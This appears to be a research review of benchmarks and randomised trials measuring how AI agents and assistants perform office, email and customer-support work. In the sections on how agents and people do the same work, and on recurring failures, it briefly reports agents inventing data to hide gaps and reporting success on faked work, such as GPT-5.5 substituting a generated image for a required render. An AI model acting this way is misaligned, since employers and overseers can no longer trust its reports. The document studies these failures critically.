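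A more recent test, *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), was published in November by researchers at Alibaba and a university in Guangzhou. It has 420 requests in Chinese, each confined to one function, such as administration, finance or procurement, in a simulated company of 75 employees. In one, the agent must find the head of the design department, identify that person's main email account and switch on an out-of-office message. An agent passes a task if both its answer and the final state of the database are right. Across 124 combinations of model and software, the median passed 67.9 percent of tasks and the best, which used Kimi K3, passed 76.4 percent.

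The results also allow a rough test of the compounding calculation. The table gives the average number of calls to the company's software in the researchers' own solutions. The last column gives the success rate per call that would produce the median score if errors were independent.

| Type of request | Average calls needed | Median pass rate | Implied success per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 1.5 | 83.8% | 89% |
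| A chain in which one call uses the result of another | 3.3 | 71.8% | 91% |
| Several elements, such as filtering, conditions and checks | 7.7 | 56.6% | 93% |

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but less often than the formula predicts. If every call succeeded 89 percent of the time, only 41 percent of the longest tasks, those with seven or eight calls, would pass. The median pass rate on these tasks was 57 percent. Two likely reasons for the difference are that an agent can misunderstand a request only once, however many steps follow, and that it can correct some mistakes along the way. The implied success rates per call are rough, because agents often took more steps than the researchers' solutions did. A 57 percent pass rate is still too low to leave an agent in charge of a supplier mailbox unsupervised.

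*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) uses still harder rules and records. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells software that connects office programs, and they based the tasks on patterns in how its customers use it. An agent may have to work across an inbox, a calendar and a customer database, find out how to operate each, follow a policy document and ignore misleading records. According to *AssetForge* (2026), the public version has 100 tasks in each of six departments, including finance, human resources and customer support, and a task counts only if the final state is entirely correct. At its launch in April 2026, the best models scored below 10 percent. This score is probably out of date because models have improved since then. The design resembles a real accounts mailbox more closely than WorkBench's does.

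An agent's success can vary widely between clerical tasks in the same healthcare office. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 73.3 percent of orders for medical equipment, 38.3 percent of requests for an insurer's advance approval of treatment, and 25.0 percent of appeals against an insurer's refusal. The last two tasks involve longer sequences of actions and more reasoning about the patient's case. In a different software setup, the same model completed none of the equipment orders. Liu and colleagues found that the same model's score typically varied by 8.6 points across five setups. An employer therefore needs to test the whole system it plans to use, not just the model.

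### Customers, and the same job done twice

Many office requests arrive incomplete, so the agent has to ask questions. τ-bench tests this with a simulated customer. The agent talks to the customer, uses the company's software and must follow a policy manual, according to Steel.dev's *τ-bench*. The original version covers an online shop and an airline.

By mid-2026, leading results were around 90 percent on newer retail and telecom versions of the benchmark, according to *tau-bench* on LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores. One developer's model scored 69.9 percent on retail, 76.7 percent on airline and 38.1 percent on a newer banking version. The older airline scores are not very reliable, because Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty, with problems such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

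τ-bench also measures how often an agent succeeds on the same task several times in a row. This matters in an office, where similar queries arrive every day. The recruitment and AI training company Mercor uses the same kind of measure in a test of banking, consulting and legal work. There, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 the highest score for a single attempt, 68.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, with success on all four attempts at 56.3 percent of the tasks.

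An agent with a 68.6 percent chance of success on every task would succeed four times in a row on only 22 percent of tasks. GPT-6 Astra did much better than that, although its single-attempt score was no higher than Claude Fable 5.1's, so its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. A company could run an agent repeatedly on old emails to find the types of query it nearly always handles correctly, and leave the others to clerks.

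### Professional projects

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested AI agents on projects contributed by professionals who had already completed them, in many cases over days or weeks. An agent passes only if it earns full credit, usually from a program that checks the finished work. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported that the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, could complete only 26.2 percent of the assignments. A later version of the researchers' paper, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives 24.0 percent for the same system.

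Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard page, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5 percent on a revised set of 122 tasks, so the figure of one task in four is out of date. The revised set seems somewhat easier, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2 percent on the old one and 43.4 percent on the new one, but most of the improvement is real. The pass rate also doesn't count a lot of nearly finished work. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9 percent of the tasks and earned 77.4 percent of the available credit.

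Neither figure applies to clerks, because only 19 of the 122 tasks come from business and finance, such as pricing stock options and extracting a company's accounts from its annual filing. Other tasks involve brain scans, circuit boards and video effects.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is even further from clerical work. It contains 240 freelance projects, most from freelancers who find work through the online marketplace Upwork. Half took the freelancer 11.5 hours or more. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. At the 2025 launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

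The projects in the Remote Labor Index are mostly design and technical work, such as 3D models, architectural drawings, animation and audio. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required interaction with other people, which takes up much of a clerk's day. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent of the index's projects but matched or beat professionals in 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons, so the index is a poor guide to how well models produce office documents.

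In the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less successful on longer projects. They still could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours. A short clerical task is therefore not necessarily easy for an agent.

### How agents and people do the same work

Few studies compare how people and agents do the same job. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) does so for tasks involving data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers recorded what each did on the computer and converted the recordings into sequences of steps, so they could compare the methods as well as the results.

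People mostly worked by clicking through programs, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even visual design. The agents were 88.3 percent faster and cost 90.4 to 96.2 percent less, but they produced worse work and invented data to hide gaps in it.

In an office, the time spent checking the agent's work would offset much of that speed, especially if the agent might have invented data, because a made-up invoice number looks as plausible as a real one. The study covers skilled tasks and agents from 2025, so its figures for speed and cost don't apply directly to a mailbox in late 2026. The finding about method will probably stay relevant for longer. Writing code works well for moving 500 addresses from a spreadsheet to a database but helps much less with a supplier's ambiguous complaint.

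### Failures that have shrunk and failures that recur

Several mistakes that were common on WorkBench in 2024 have nearly disappeared. Models used to issue commands in the wrong format, which the software now prevents. They also copied a sample email address from the instructions instead of looking up the real one, booked calendar slots that were already taken, and changed the wrong event. Styles and Miller found almost none of these errors in the best current models, though GPT-5.5 sent one email to a sample address.

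Errors caused by missing context have proved harder to eliminate. WorkBench's search tools often return no more than five results, and even strong models sometimes treat these as the full list. An agent might then tell a supplier that there are five unpaid invoices when there are nine. In Mercor's test, agents received instructions saying that useful information might be in the messages and files. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1 percent of its attempts, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15 percent, although both did considerably better when they searched. Because the information was available, these errors are partly a failure to search, which better instructions or software could reduce.

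Acting on the wrong record is now rare in simple tests, but it remains the most worrying error in office work because the damage may go unnoticed. In one WorkBench task, an agent had to book a meeting with a colleague only if the colleague had overdue tasks. The colleague had two tasks due that day and none overdue, but the agent booked the meeting anyway. Newer tests check for this kind of damage. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) specifies which records must change and which must not, so an agent fails if it issues the right refund but also alters another customer's order.

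Agents still report success on incomplete or faked work. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 had to deliver a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures rendered from it. Its 3D model was crude, and it made a convincing picture with an image generator instead of rendering one from the model. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were generally too optimistic about their own work, and that results improved when a second agent reviewed each project and sent it back for revision.

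A second agent is not a reliable judge of whether the work is finished. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an automated one, the automated judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. Office records are easier to check than projects such as bathroom designs. A short program can confirm that the agent added the note to the right supplier's account and that the invoice is still on hold, without relying on the agent's own report. A clerk still has to judge whether the agent was right to put the invoice on hold.

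## Randomised trials of assistants for writing and email

Unlike the agents tested in the previous section, which worked alone, an assistant gives its output to a person, who decides what to use. Researchers run randomised trials to measure how much faster or better people work with this kind of help. They choose at random who gets the model, so any difference between the groups must be due to the model or to chance. In laboratory trials, participants do set tasks, usually online, while in workplace trials, employees do their ordinary jobs.

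*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports productivity gains of about 20 to 60 percent in controlled laboratory trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. In Microsoft's Copilot experiment, the largest trial of an assistant for email, workers who received Copilot spent about 12 percent less time on email, but the researchers found no sign that they got more work done.

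### Professional writing with ChatGPT in 2023

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 444 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers for an online experiment. Each wrote two pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the two pieces, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a text editor, which took similar effort but did not help with the writing.

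Three experienced professionals from the writer's occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the writer had used ChatGPT. Most participants earned a dollar for each point, and some of them earned a further $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between their grades for the same piece.

On the second piece of writing, the group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average and the group with it took 17, a drop of 37 percent. The average grade rose from 3.8 to 4.5. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because about a fifth of the people who could use it didn't, and 10 to 20 percent of the other group used it anyway. The published version of the study, with 453 participants, found a 40 percent drop in time and an 18 percent rise in quality. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's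 *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), people who had ChatGPT in the experiment were twice as likely to report using it in their real jobs two weeks later.

Cutting the time per piece from 27 minutes to 17 can be described as 37 percent less time or as 59 percent more output per hour, since the writer can produce 3.5 pieces an hour instead of 2.2. The percentage gain in quality depends on the grading scale. A rise from 3.8 to 4.5 is about 20 percent on a scale that starts at 1. If the graders had used a scale from 0 to 6, the same answers would have scored 2.8 and 3.5, a rise of about 27 percent. Comparing percentage gains in quality between studies is therefore risky.

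ChatGPT helped weak writers the most. Among participants without it, those who scored one point higher than others on the first piece scored about half a point higher on the second. With ChatGPT, the gap was a quarter of a point. ChatGPT users with low grades on the first piece improved their grades and worked faster, while those with high grades kept them and also worked faster. Luck on the first piece can't explain the smaller gap, because it affected both groups equally.

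All of these writers had degrees and professional jobs, so the result doesn't show that clerks would gain more than managers. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment on people with different levels of education. Using a model narrowed the productivity gap between them, but the gap was still there in a follow-up exercise without the model. The less educated participants could do better work with the tool but had not acquired the skill themselves, so an employer would lose the benefit whenever the tool was unavailable.

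ChatGPT did most of the writing in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Of the participants who had it, 68 percent said they submitted its first answer without editing, and on average people spent only three more minutes on the task after pasting in a large block of text. Graders scored their work no higher than ChatGPT's unedited answers, and time spent editing made no difference to the grade. But participants reported that the share of their time spent on drafting fell by more than half and the share spent on editing more than doubled, so some of them probably counted reading ChatGPT's answer as editing.

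The experiment was therefore closer to unattended automation than you would expect from its design. This was safe because nobody sent the press releases or emails, and a mistake could cost a participant a few dollars at most. In an MIT News article, Noy expects smaller speed gains in real jobs, where people need time to check facts and write instructions for the model. A clerk who pasted in a reply to the supplier and moved on after three minutes might well have missed the two extra boxes.

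### Four general tasks with a 2025 model

The AI Security Institute published its pilot, which used a newer model and a broader set of tasks, in February 2026. In each of O\*NET's four groups of general work activities, it chose the activity that appears in the most occupations and designed a task for it that needed no specialist knowledge. AI graders scored the answers against a list of requirements, and people graded a sample to check the AI scores. The last column of the table shows how closely the two agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

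| Task | Quality | Time | Points per minute | Agreement of AI and human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | No clear change | No clear change | 0.82 |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | No clear change | No clear change | 0.92 |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | 0.69 |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | −42% | +102% | 0.84 |
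| All four | +25% | No clear change | +61% | |

"No clear change" means that chance could explain the difference, but some of those differences were probably large. If points rose by 25 percent and points per minute by 61 percent, time must have fallen by about 22 percent (1.25 / 1.61 = 0.78). By the same arithmetic, quality on the interpreting task rose by about 17 percent. Both calculations assume that the institute estimated all three effects in the same way for the same people. With 500 participants, the trial was too small to confirm differences of that size. If each person did one task, each comparison had only about 60 people per group.

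The planning task is the only one on which the model produced no detectable gain on any measure. The institute attributes this to the task asking for forward-looking strategic proposals, which models handle less well than the other tasks, which had definite answers. Another possibility is that the graders agreed least on this task, which would make a real gain harder to detect. The average quality gain of 25 percent is higher than the gain on either task where quality clearly improved, so the estimate for planning was probably positive but imprecise.

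None of the tasks involved writing an email. The task closest to clerical work was interpreting information for others, which a clerk does when explaining to a supplier why a payment is late. People saved the most time on that task. The planning task tested strategy, so it gives little evidence about arranging meetings.

### The average over many experiments

Forecasters have often relied on a handful of trials. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu based a 2024 estimate of the cost savings from AI on the average of two trials, one of them Noy and Zhang's. A meta-analysis combines many studies, which makes it easier to tell whether any one result is unusual.

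*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) collects 45 studies of people using generative AI for real-life tasks, about a quarter of them on programming. Its preferred estimate is that the tools raise productivity on a task by about 17 percent. Measures of quantity, such as speed, rose by 22.5 percent on average and measures of quality by 8 percent, though the data do not rule out that the two effects are equal. Noy and Zhang's 40 percent and the AI Security Institute's 25 percent are each above the average for the type of outcome measured. The two averages are not very precise, because the studies differ so much in their tasks, tools and methods.

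Small, imprecise studies in the collection tended to report larger gains than precise ones. A common reason is that researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results. Coupé and Wu correct for this by estimating the gain a perfectly precise study would find. The estimate is 7.4 percent if the exaggeration grows in proportion to a study's margin of error, and 16.7 percent if it grows with the square of the margin. They choose the second method, as is usual once the first has shown some effect. Because the two estimates differ so much, it is safer to treat 17 percent as the upper part of a range that starts at about 7.

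They also found 26 papers with results on which workers gained most. Of these, 16 concluded that less skilled or less experienced people did, six found that it depended on the outcome measured, and four found that strong performers gained most or that everyone gained about equally. Noy and Zhang's result on weak writers therefore matches the majority.

A newer and much larger collection, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. They divided the difference between group averages by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores, so the gains don't depend on the grading scale. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of those without. Noy and Zhang's gain in grades, 0.45 standard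 deviations, is close to that average, while their gain in speed, 0.83, is well above it.

In 171 of the comparisons, the experimenters had also tested the AI alone. In these, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People were apparently overruling good suggestions or accepting bad ones. Noy and Zhang's participants neither raised nor lowered the grades of ChatGPT's drafts.

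Most offices would be wrong to take this result as a reason for clerks to stop editing, because the clerk's check is meant to catch rare, expensive errors that hardly affect an average score. A grader would mark a letter down very little for one wrong digit in a bank account number. The result is more useful for deciding what kind of checking clerks should do. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they describe this finding as exploratory, since the experiments with a division of labour may differ from the others in other ways. In the invoice example, dividing the task could mean that the model writes the reply and the clerk checks the figures without rewriting the sentences.

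AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction for this meta-analysis. The researchers audited 30 papers at each stage and had a second agent, built on another company's model, check more of them. Some errors probably remain, but the main pattern matches the team's 2024 meta-analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies. The new meta-analysis also found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other people did, so trials that recruit online, as the AI Security Institute's pilot did, don't necessarily exaggerate what office staff would gain.

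### The Copilot experiment

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds a language model to the programs that many offices already use for email, documents and meetings. In laboratory trials, it sped up tasks close to clerical work. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, Edelman, Ngwe and Peng had 310 people find information in files, emails and a calendar, catch up on a missed meeting, and write marketing text. People with Copilot were faster, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy and quality.

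The workplace trial by Dillon and colleagues, which supplied the earlier figures on email hours, tested the same assistant in ordinary jobs. During the early rollout, each firm could buy at most 300 licences. Firms that joined the trial agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random, to recruit at least twice as many workers as licences being assigned, and to keep to that assignment for six months. Workers with a licence could use Copilot for whatever they liked, or not at all. The researchers compared the change in licensed workers' logged activity after the trial began with the change among unlicensed workers at the same firm.

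The table shows results for all 7,137 workers or, for some measures, only those who regularly used the program concerned. The effects are averages over everyone offered Copilot and come from the May 2025 version of the paper.

| Weekly measure | Before the trial | Effect of the offer | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | Yes |
| Time on email outside working hours | 2.19 hours | −0.30 hours | Yes |
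| Emails opened | 157.5 | −7.3 | Yes |
| Email threads replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 | No |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | Yes |
| Time in online meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | No |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | +0.1 hours | No |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | No |

The time saved on email is well established, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 1.7 hours a week. The saving appeared in the first month and lasted. The increase in email-free time largely reflects the same saving, since spending less time in the mailbox leaves longer gaps between visits.

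Almost a quarter of the saving (0.30 of 1.29 hours) came from outside the worker's normal eight hours. This gave workers a little more free time, but an employer who pays a salary could redirect only the hour or so saved within the working day to other work. A firm that multiplied all 1.29 hours by the hourly wage would overstate its gain.

People opened about 5 percent fewer emails, probably because Copilot summarised threads for them, but they replied to as many as before and took no longer to reply. This suggests they weren't missing emails that needed an answer. The logs can't show whether the summaries left out things that mattered but needed no reply, such as a supplier's notice of a price rise.

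Document completion times fell less than Noy and Zhang's results would suggest. The average time from first edit to completion fell by 4.9 hours from 187, which could easily be due to chance. For documents with more than one author, it fell by 42 hours from 288, a clear effect, but for single-author documents it did not fall. These times include nights and weekends, so they measure how soon a document was ready, not how much work it took. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may have been more comfortable using Copilot to track their colleagues' changes than to write.

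Copilot had no measurable effect on time in meetings, although workers used it there more than anywhere else. In the latest version of their paper, Dillon and colleagues again found no change in the quantity or mix of tasks workers did. The trial therefore shows that workers spent less time on the same email, but not whether productivity rose, because nobody measured what they did with the time they saved.

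### Three versions, three headline numbers

The paper has been through several versions, and news reports quote different savings depending on which one the writer read.

| Version | Workers | Who counts as a user | Months covered | Hours saved per user | Hours saved per worker offered Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Over 6,000 in 56 firms | Used Copilot in at least 42% of weeks | All six | Almost 3 (25%) | 1.4 |
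| May 2025 | 7,137 in 66 firms | Used it in at least half of the weeks | All six | 3.6 (31%) | 1.3 |
| November 2025 | 7,137 in 66 firms | The 80% of workers offered Copilot who used it | Last three | About 2 (17%) | About 1.4 (12%) |

The last column hardly changes, but the saving per user does, because it is the last column divided by the share of workers who became users because of the offer. That share was a little over a third in the May version and about 70 percent (1.4 / 2) in the November version. A stricter definition of a user lowers the share and so raises the saving per user.

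The May figure is probably too high, because it attributes any time that lighter users saved to the heavier ones. The November definition includes nearly everyone who used the tool, so its two hours are a better estimate of what a typical user saves. It also excludes the first three months, when people were still learning.

In the latest estimate, workers offered Copilot saved an average of 1.4 hours a week, or 12 percent, which is about 17 minutes per working day. The figure comes from a summary, Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, but it is consistent with the other versions of the study.

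*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same trial, found that people who used Copilot at least once a week spent half an hour less per week reading email, a fall of 18 percent. That implies they had been reading email for about 2.8 hours a week, compared with 11.7 hours in the later paper. The earlier report counts only reading time, while the later paper also includes pauses between emails. Users therefore saved either half an hour or at least two hours a week, depending on the measure, but the percentages are similar (18 and 17). The percentages are probably safer to apply to another office.

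Microsoft, which sells Copilot, was closely involved in the trial. Three of the paper's four authors worked for the company, its marketing team recruited the firms, and the data came from its software. Microsoft reviewed the paper for privacy, and Dillon and colleagues say they had full discretion over the results. The lottery and the automatic logs leave little room for bias in the comparison. The choice of firms is more of a concern, because early adopters are probably keener on the tool than most. The results were also not especially flattering to Microsoft, since the paper reports no effect on meetings and its latest version lowered the reported saving per user.

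### Why the gains are smaller at work

In a laboratory, the researchers choose the tasks, and they usually choose ones that suit the tool. Noy and Zhang's participants spent all their time on writing, and the model could do nearly all of it. Drafting is a quarter of the clerk's work on the unpaid invoice, so cutting drafting time by 37 percent would cut the total time by about 9 percent. In the Copilot trial, the 1.4 hours saved each week were 12 percent of the time spent on email but only 3.5 percent of a 40-hour week.

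Many people don't use the tools they have. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, 81 percent of the people with access to ChatGPT used it, minutes after a lesson on how to use it. In the Copilot trial, workers with a licence used it in 41 percent of weeks on average, and 10 percent never used it. Weekly use peaked at 55 percent at the start and settled at about 37 percent. Use ranged from 6 to 75 percent of weeks across firms, and a person's firm predicted use better than their previous habits with email, meetings and documents did. Training or managers' attitudes may explain the differences between firms, but the researchers had no data on either.

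Low use extends beyond Copilot. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that Americans use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

A worker can reorganise a mailbox alone, but shortening a weekly meeting takes everyone's agreement. This may help explain why meeting time did not change in the Copilot trial, where the median worker had one close colleague with a licence. Dillon and colleagues also considered whether Copilot made meetings more useful, so that people moved other work into them and cancelled out any time saved. That should also have changed the kinds of meetings people held, but they found little sign of this.

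The researchers also checked whether Copilot had larger effects on people with more colleagues who had it, and found no clear difference. This weakens the explanation somewhat, but the test was not strong, because even in the half of the sample with more licensed colleagues, only 37 percent of a worker's close colleagues had a licence on average. A trial that gave Copilot to some whole departments and not to others would test the explanation properly.

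Online participants also have different incentives from employees. They can leave as soon as they finish, while employees who finish an email early still have the rest of the workday ahead. Employees face the consequences of their mistakes, so they have more reason to check their work.

The age of the tools may explain little of the gap. Copilot was in its first year, and its mail functions were limited to jobs such as summarising threads, flagging messages that needed a reply and drafting answers. But the ChatGPT that Noy and Zhang tested was older and produced larger gains. The Copilot result is a weaker guide to current assistants, because since the middle of the trial the best agents have gone from completing fewer than half of WorkBench's simple office requests to nearly all of them. A current assistant could probably save more time on email than the 2023 version did, though its users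 would still work with colleagues who don't use it.

### Trials from 2026

In 2023, Copilot could search a worker's own mail and files. Newer assistants draw on the whole firm's knowledge, which might help clerks look things up, the slowest step in their job. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of such an assistant with 316 employees in 42 teams. Employees who had it became more central in their firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks, and their productivity and satisfaction rose. Colleagues turned to specialists more often, and generalists had the larger productivity gains.

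If that is right, an assistant can change how people work together, which Copilot did not do in the earlier trial. The result is mildly encouraging for clerical work, because a clerk is closer to a generalist than to a specialist. But it comes from a second-hand summary of one fairly small trial, so it deserves less weight than the email hours logged in the Copilot trial.

A planned trial in the AEA RCT Registry, *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, will give all participants the same four tasks, covering writing, combining information from several sources, creativity and interpreting data. A control group will work without AI. The researchers will measure time and quality on a common scale and average them into one score. Like points per minute, this score can rise when quality falls. If a model made people faster by 0.8 standard deviations and their work worse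 by 0.2, the score would rise by 0.3. Registering the method in advance at least prevents the researchers from choosing whichever measure looks best afterwards.

In all of these trials, a person did the work with a model's help. An employer deciding whether to hand a mailbox to an agent would need a different trial, one that randomly assigns incoming emails to the agent or a clerk and counts all the staff time each email takes, including checking and corrections.

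## Trials in customer support and telephone work

Productivity is easier to measure in customer support than in office email. Software assigns cases from a queue and records when each one starts and ends, and the company can see whether the customer came back with the same problem. Many customers also leave a rating. Researchers can therefore count solved problems per hour, which nobody did for the office workers who received Copilot.

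Customer support resembles a clerk's handling of standard enquiries, since the worker looks up an order or account, follows a procedure and writes a reply. Many support workers are new. Industry estimates suggest that 60 percent of contact centre staff leave each year, and that each departure costs American firms $10,000 to $20,000.

### An assistant trained on the best workers' chats

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells software to small American businesses. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions in chats that lasted about 40 minutes, often handling several at once. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies and links to internal documents. Only the worker could see these suggestions, and the worker was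 free to ignore them.

Workers received the tool at different times because only two people ran the training, in small groups, and the budget limited the number of places. The researchers could therefore compare the change in a worker's output after getting the tool with the change among workers who didn't yet have it. Managers chose who went first, rather than assigning workers at random. The workers they chose were already solving 2.0 problems an hour before they got the tool, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it.

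The estimated gain depends on what the comparison controls for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour, 47 percent more than workers who never had it. The gain was 24 percent after controlling for location and date, and 15 percent, or 0.30 more solved problems an hour, after also controlling for each worker's earlier output and experience. A randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results, but the records don't show which workers were in its control group, so the researchers compared the pilot workers with all the others.

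Chats became 8.5 percent shorter, which by itself would let a worker handle about 9 percent more of them. Chats per hour rose by about 15 percent, so workers must also have handled more chats at once. The share of problems solved stayed at a little over 80 percent, and customer satisfaction didn't change. The time saved is a gain in labour productivity because a support worker who finishes early can take the next customer.

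Beginners and weak performers gained most. The researchers ranked workers by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction. The bottom fifth solved 36 percent more problems an hour with the tool. The top fifth solved no more than before, and their solution rate and customer ratings fell slightly. Workers in their first month gained 0.7 solved problems an hour, and those with over a year's experience gained nothing. New workers who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 solved problems an hour in two months, while those without it took eight to ten. (People often quote gains of 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices, which come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' first version, in 2023.)

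The developer had trained the model on past support chats, labelled with their length and whether they solved the problem, and given extra weight to chats by top performers. Beginners who followed the suggestions were in effect copying strong colleagues, who already did most of what the model suggested. The chats are consistent with this explanation, since weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones.

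This is good evidence that even a 2020 model could supply much of what separates a beginner from a worker with six months' experience, but it doesn't show that the model could have done the beginner's job. Workers followed only 38 percent of its suggestions on average, and it made none in 30 to 40 percent of chats. Someone still had to recognise the bad suggestions, which beginners could apparently do.

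Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that novices' gains in simple experiments may come from submitting AI text unchanged. Software failures at the support company made it possible to test whether its beginners had learned anything. When the assistant stopped working, people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Failures were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that workers kept some of the skill.

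### A bigger trial and a smaller gain

A randomised trial at the Chinese company Alibaba found a much smaller gain in speed. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, followed 5,940 fairly new support workers who handled returns, refunds and other order problems on the shopping site Taobao in early 2024. Half of them received an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers with the assistant identified the problem 7.9 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent (about five seconds) shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

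The assistant shortened chats only slightly, partly because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of them. Ni and colleagues estimate that the effects of using the assistant were about four times as large, which would still shorten a chat by only about 4 percent. The assistant also helped mainly at the start, with identifying the problem, which took 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. Workers might then need to contact a seller or get approval for a refund, and customers spent more than four minutes of the average chat composing replies or doing something else.

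As at the American company, the weakest workers improved most and the best got worse. The top fifth's ratings fell, and more of their customers came back within three days. These workers spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant, and their customers waited longer for replies. A firm could reasonably give such a tool to new staff and let its best people switch it off.

### An agent that answers the customer itself

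In August 2024, Alibaba tested an agent that replied to customers and carried out the procedure itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The company first sorted chats into standard problems that the agent might solve and others that it would not attempt. Workers in the treatment group supervised the agent on the standard problems and took over when necessary, while the control group handled all chats themselves.

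Software monitored the AI agent and called in a supervisor when it detected trouble, and supervisors could also step in on their own. Standard chats became 16.8 percent shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back within seven days, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five. The table compares each kind of chat with similar ones handled entirely by people.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back | Rating out of 5 |
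|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

These breakdowns are less reliable than the overall result because the researchers had to match chats with similar ones in the control group instead of relying on random assignment. Even so, the table shows that when the handover came late, after the software had detected an upset customer, the supervisor often couldn't repair the conversation. Supervisors also made less effort in these chats, writing fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. When the handover came early for a technical reason, supervisors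 preserved the quality but the customer had to wait longer.

Customers gave much lower ratings to chats that the agent finished alone, even though they were no more likely to contact support again. This result is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's manner, but some may also have given up on getting help.

Only 5.8 percent of chats were standard enough for the agent to attempt. It finished 35 percent of those alone, or about 2 percent of all chats. Supervisors also gave more attention to their other chats, which became slightly faster and earned slightly better ratings. Across all chats, average length fell by 3.2 percent and ratings did not clearly change.

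The trial used an early agent. Newer models do much better on simulated support cases, so a repeat would probably leave far less for people to finish. Simulations cannot show whether real customers would prefer the newer agents.

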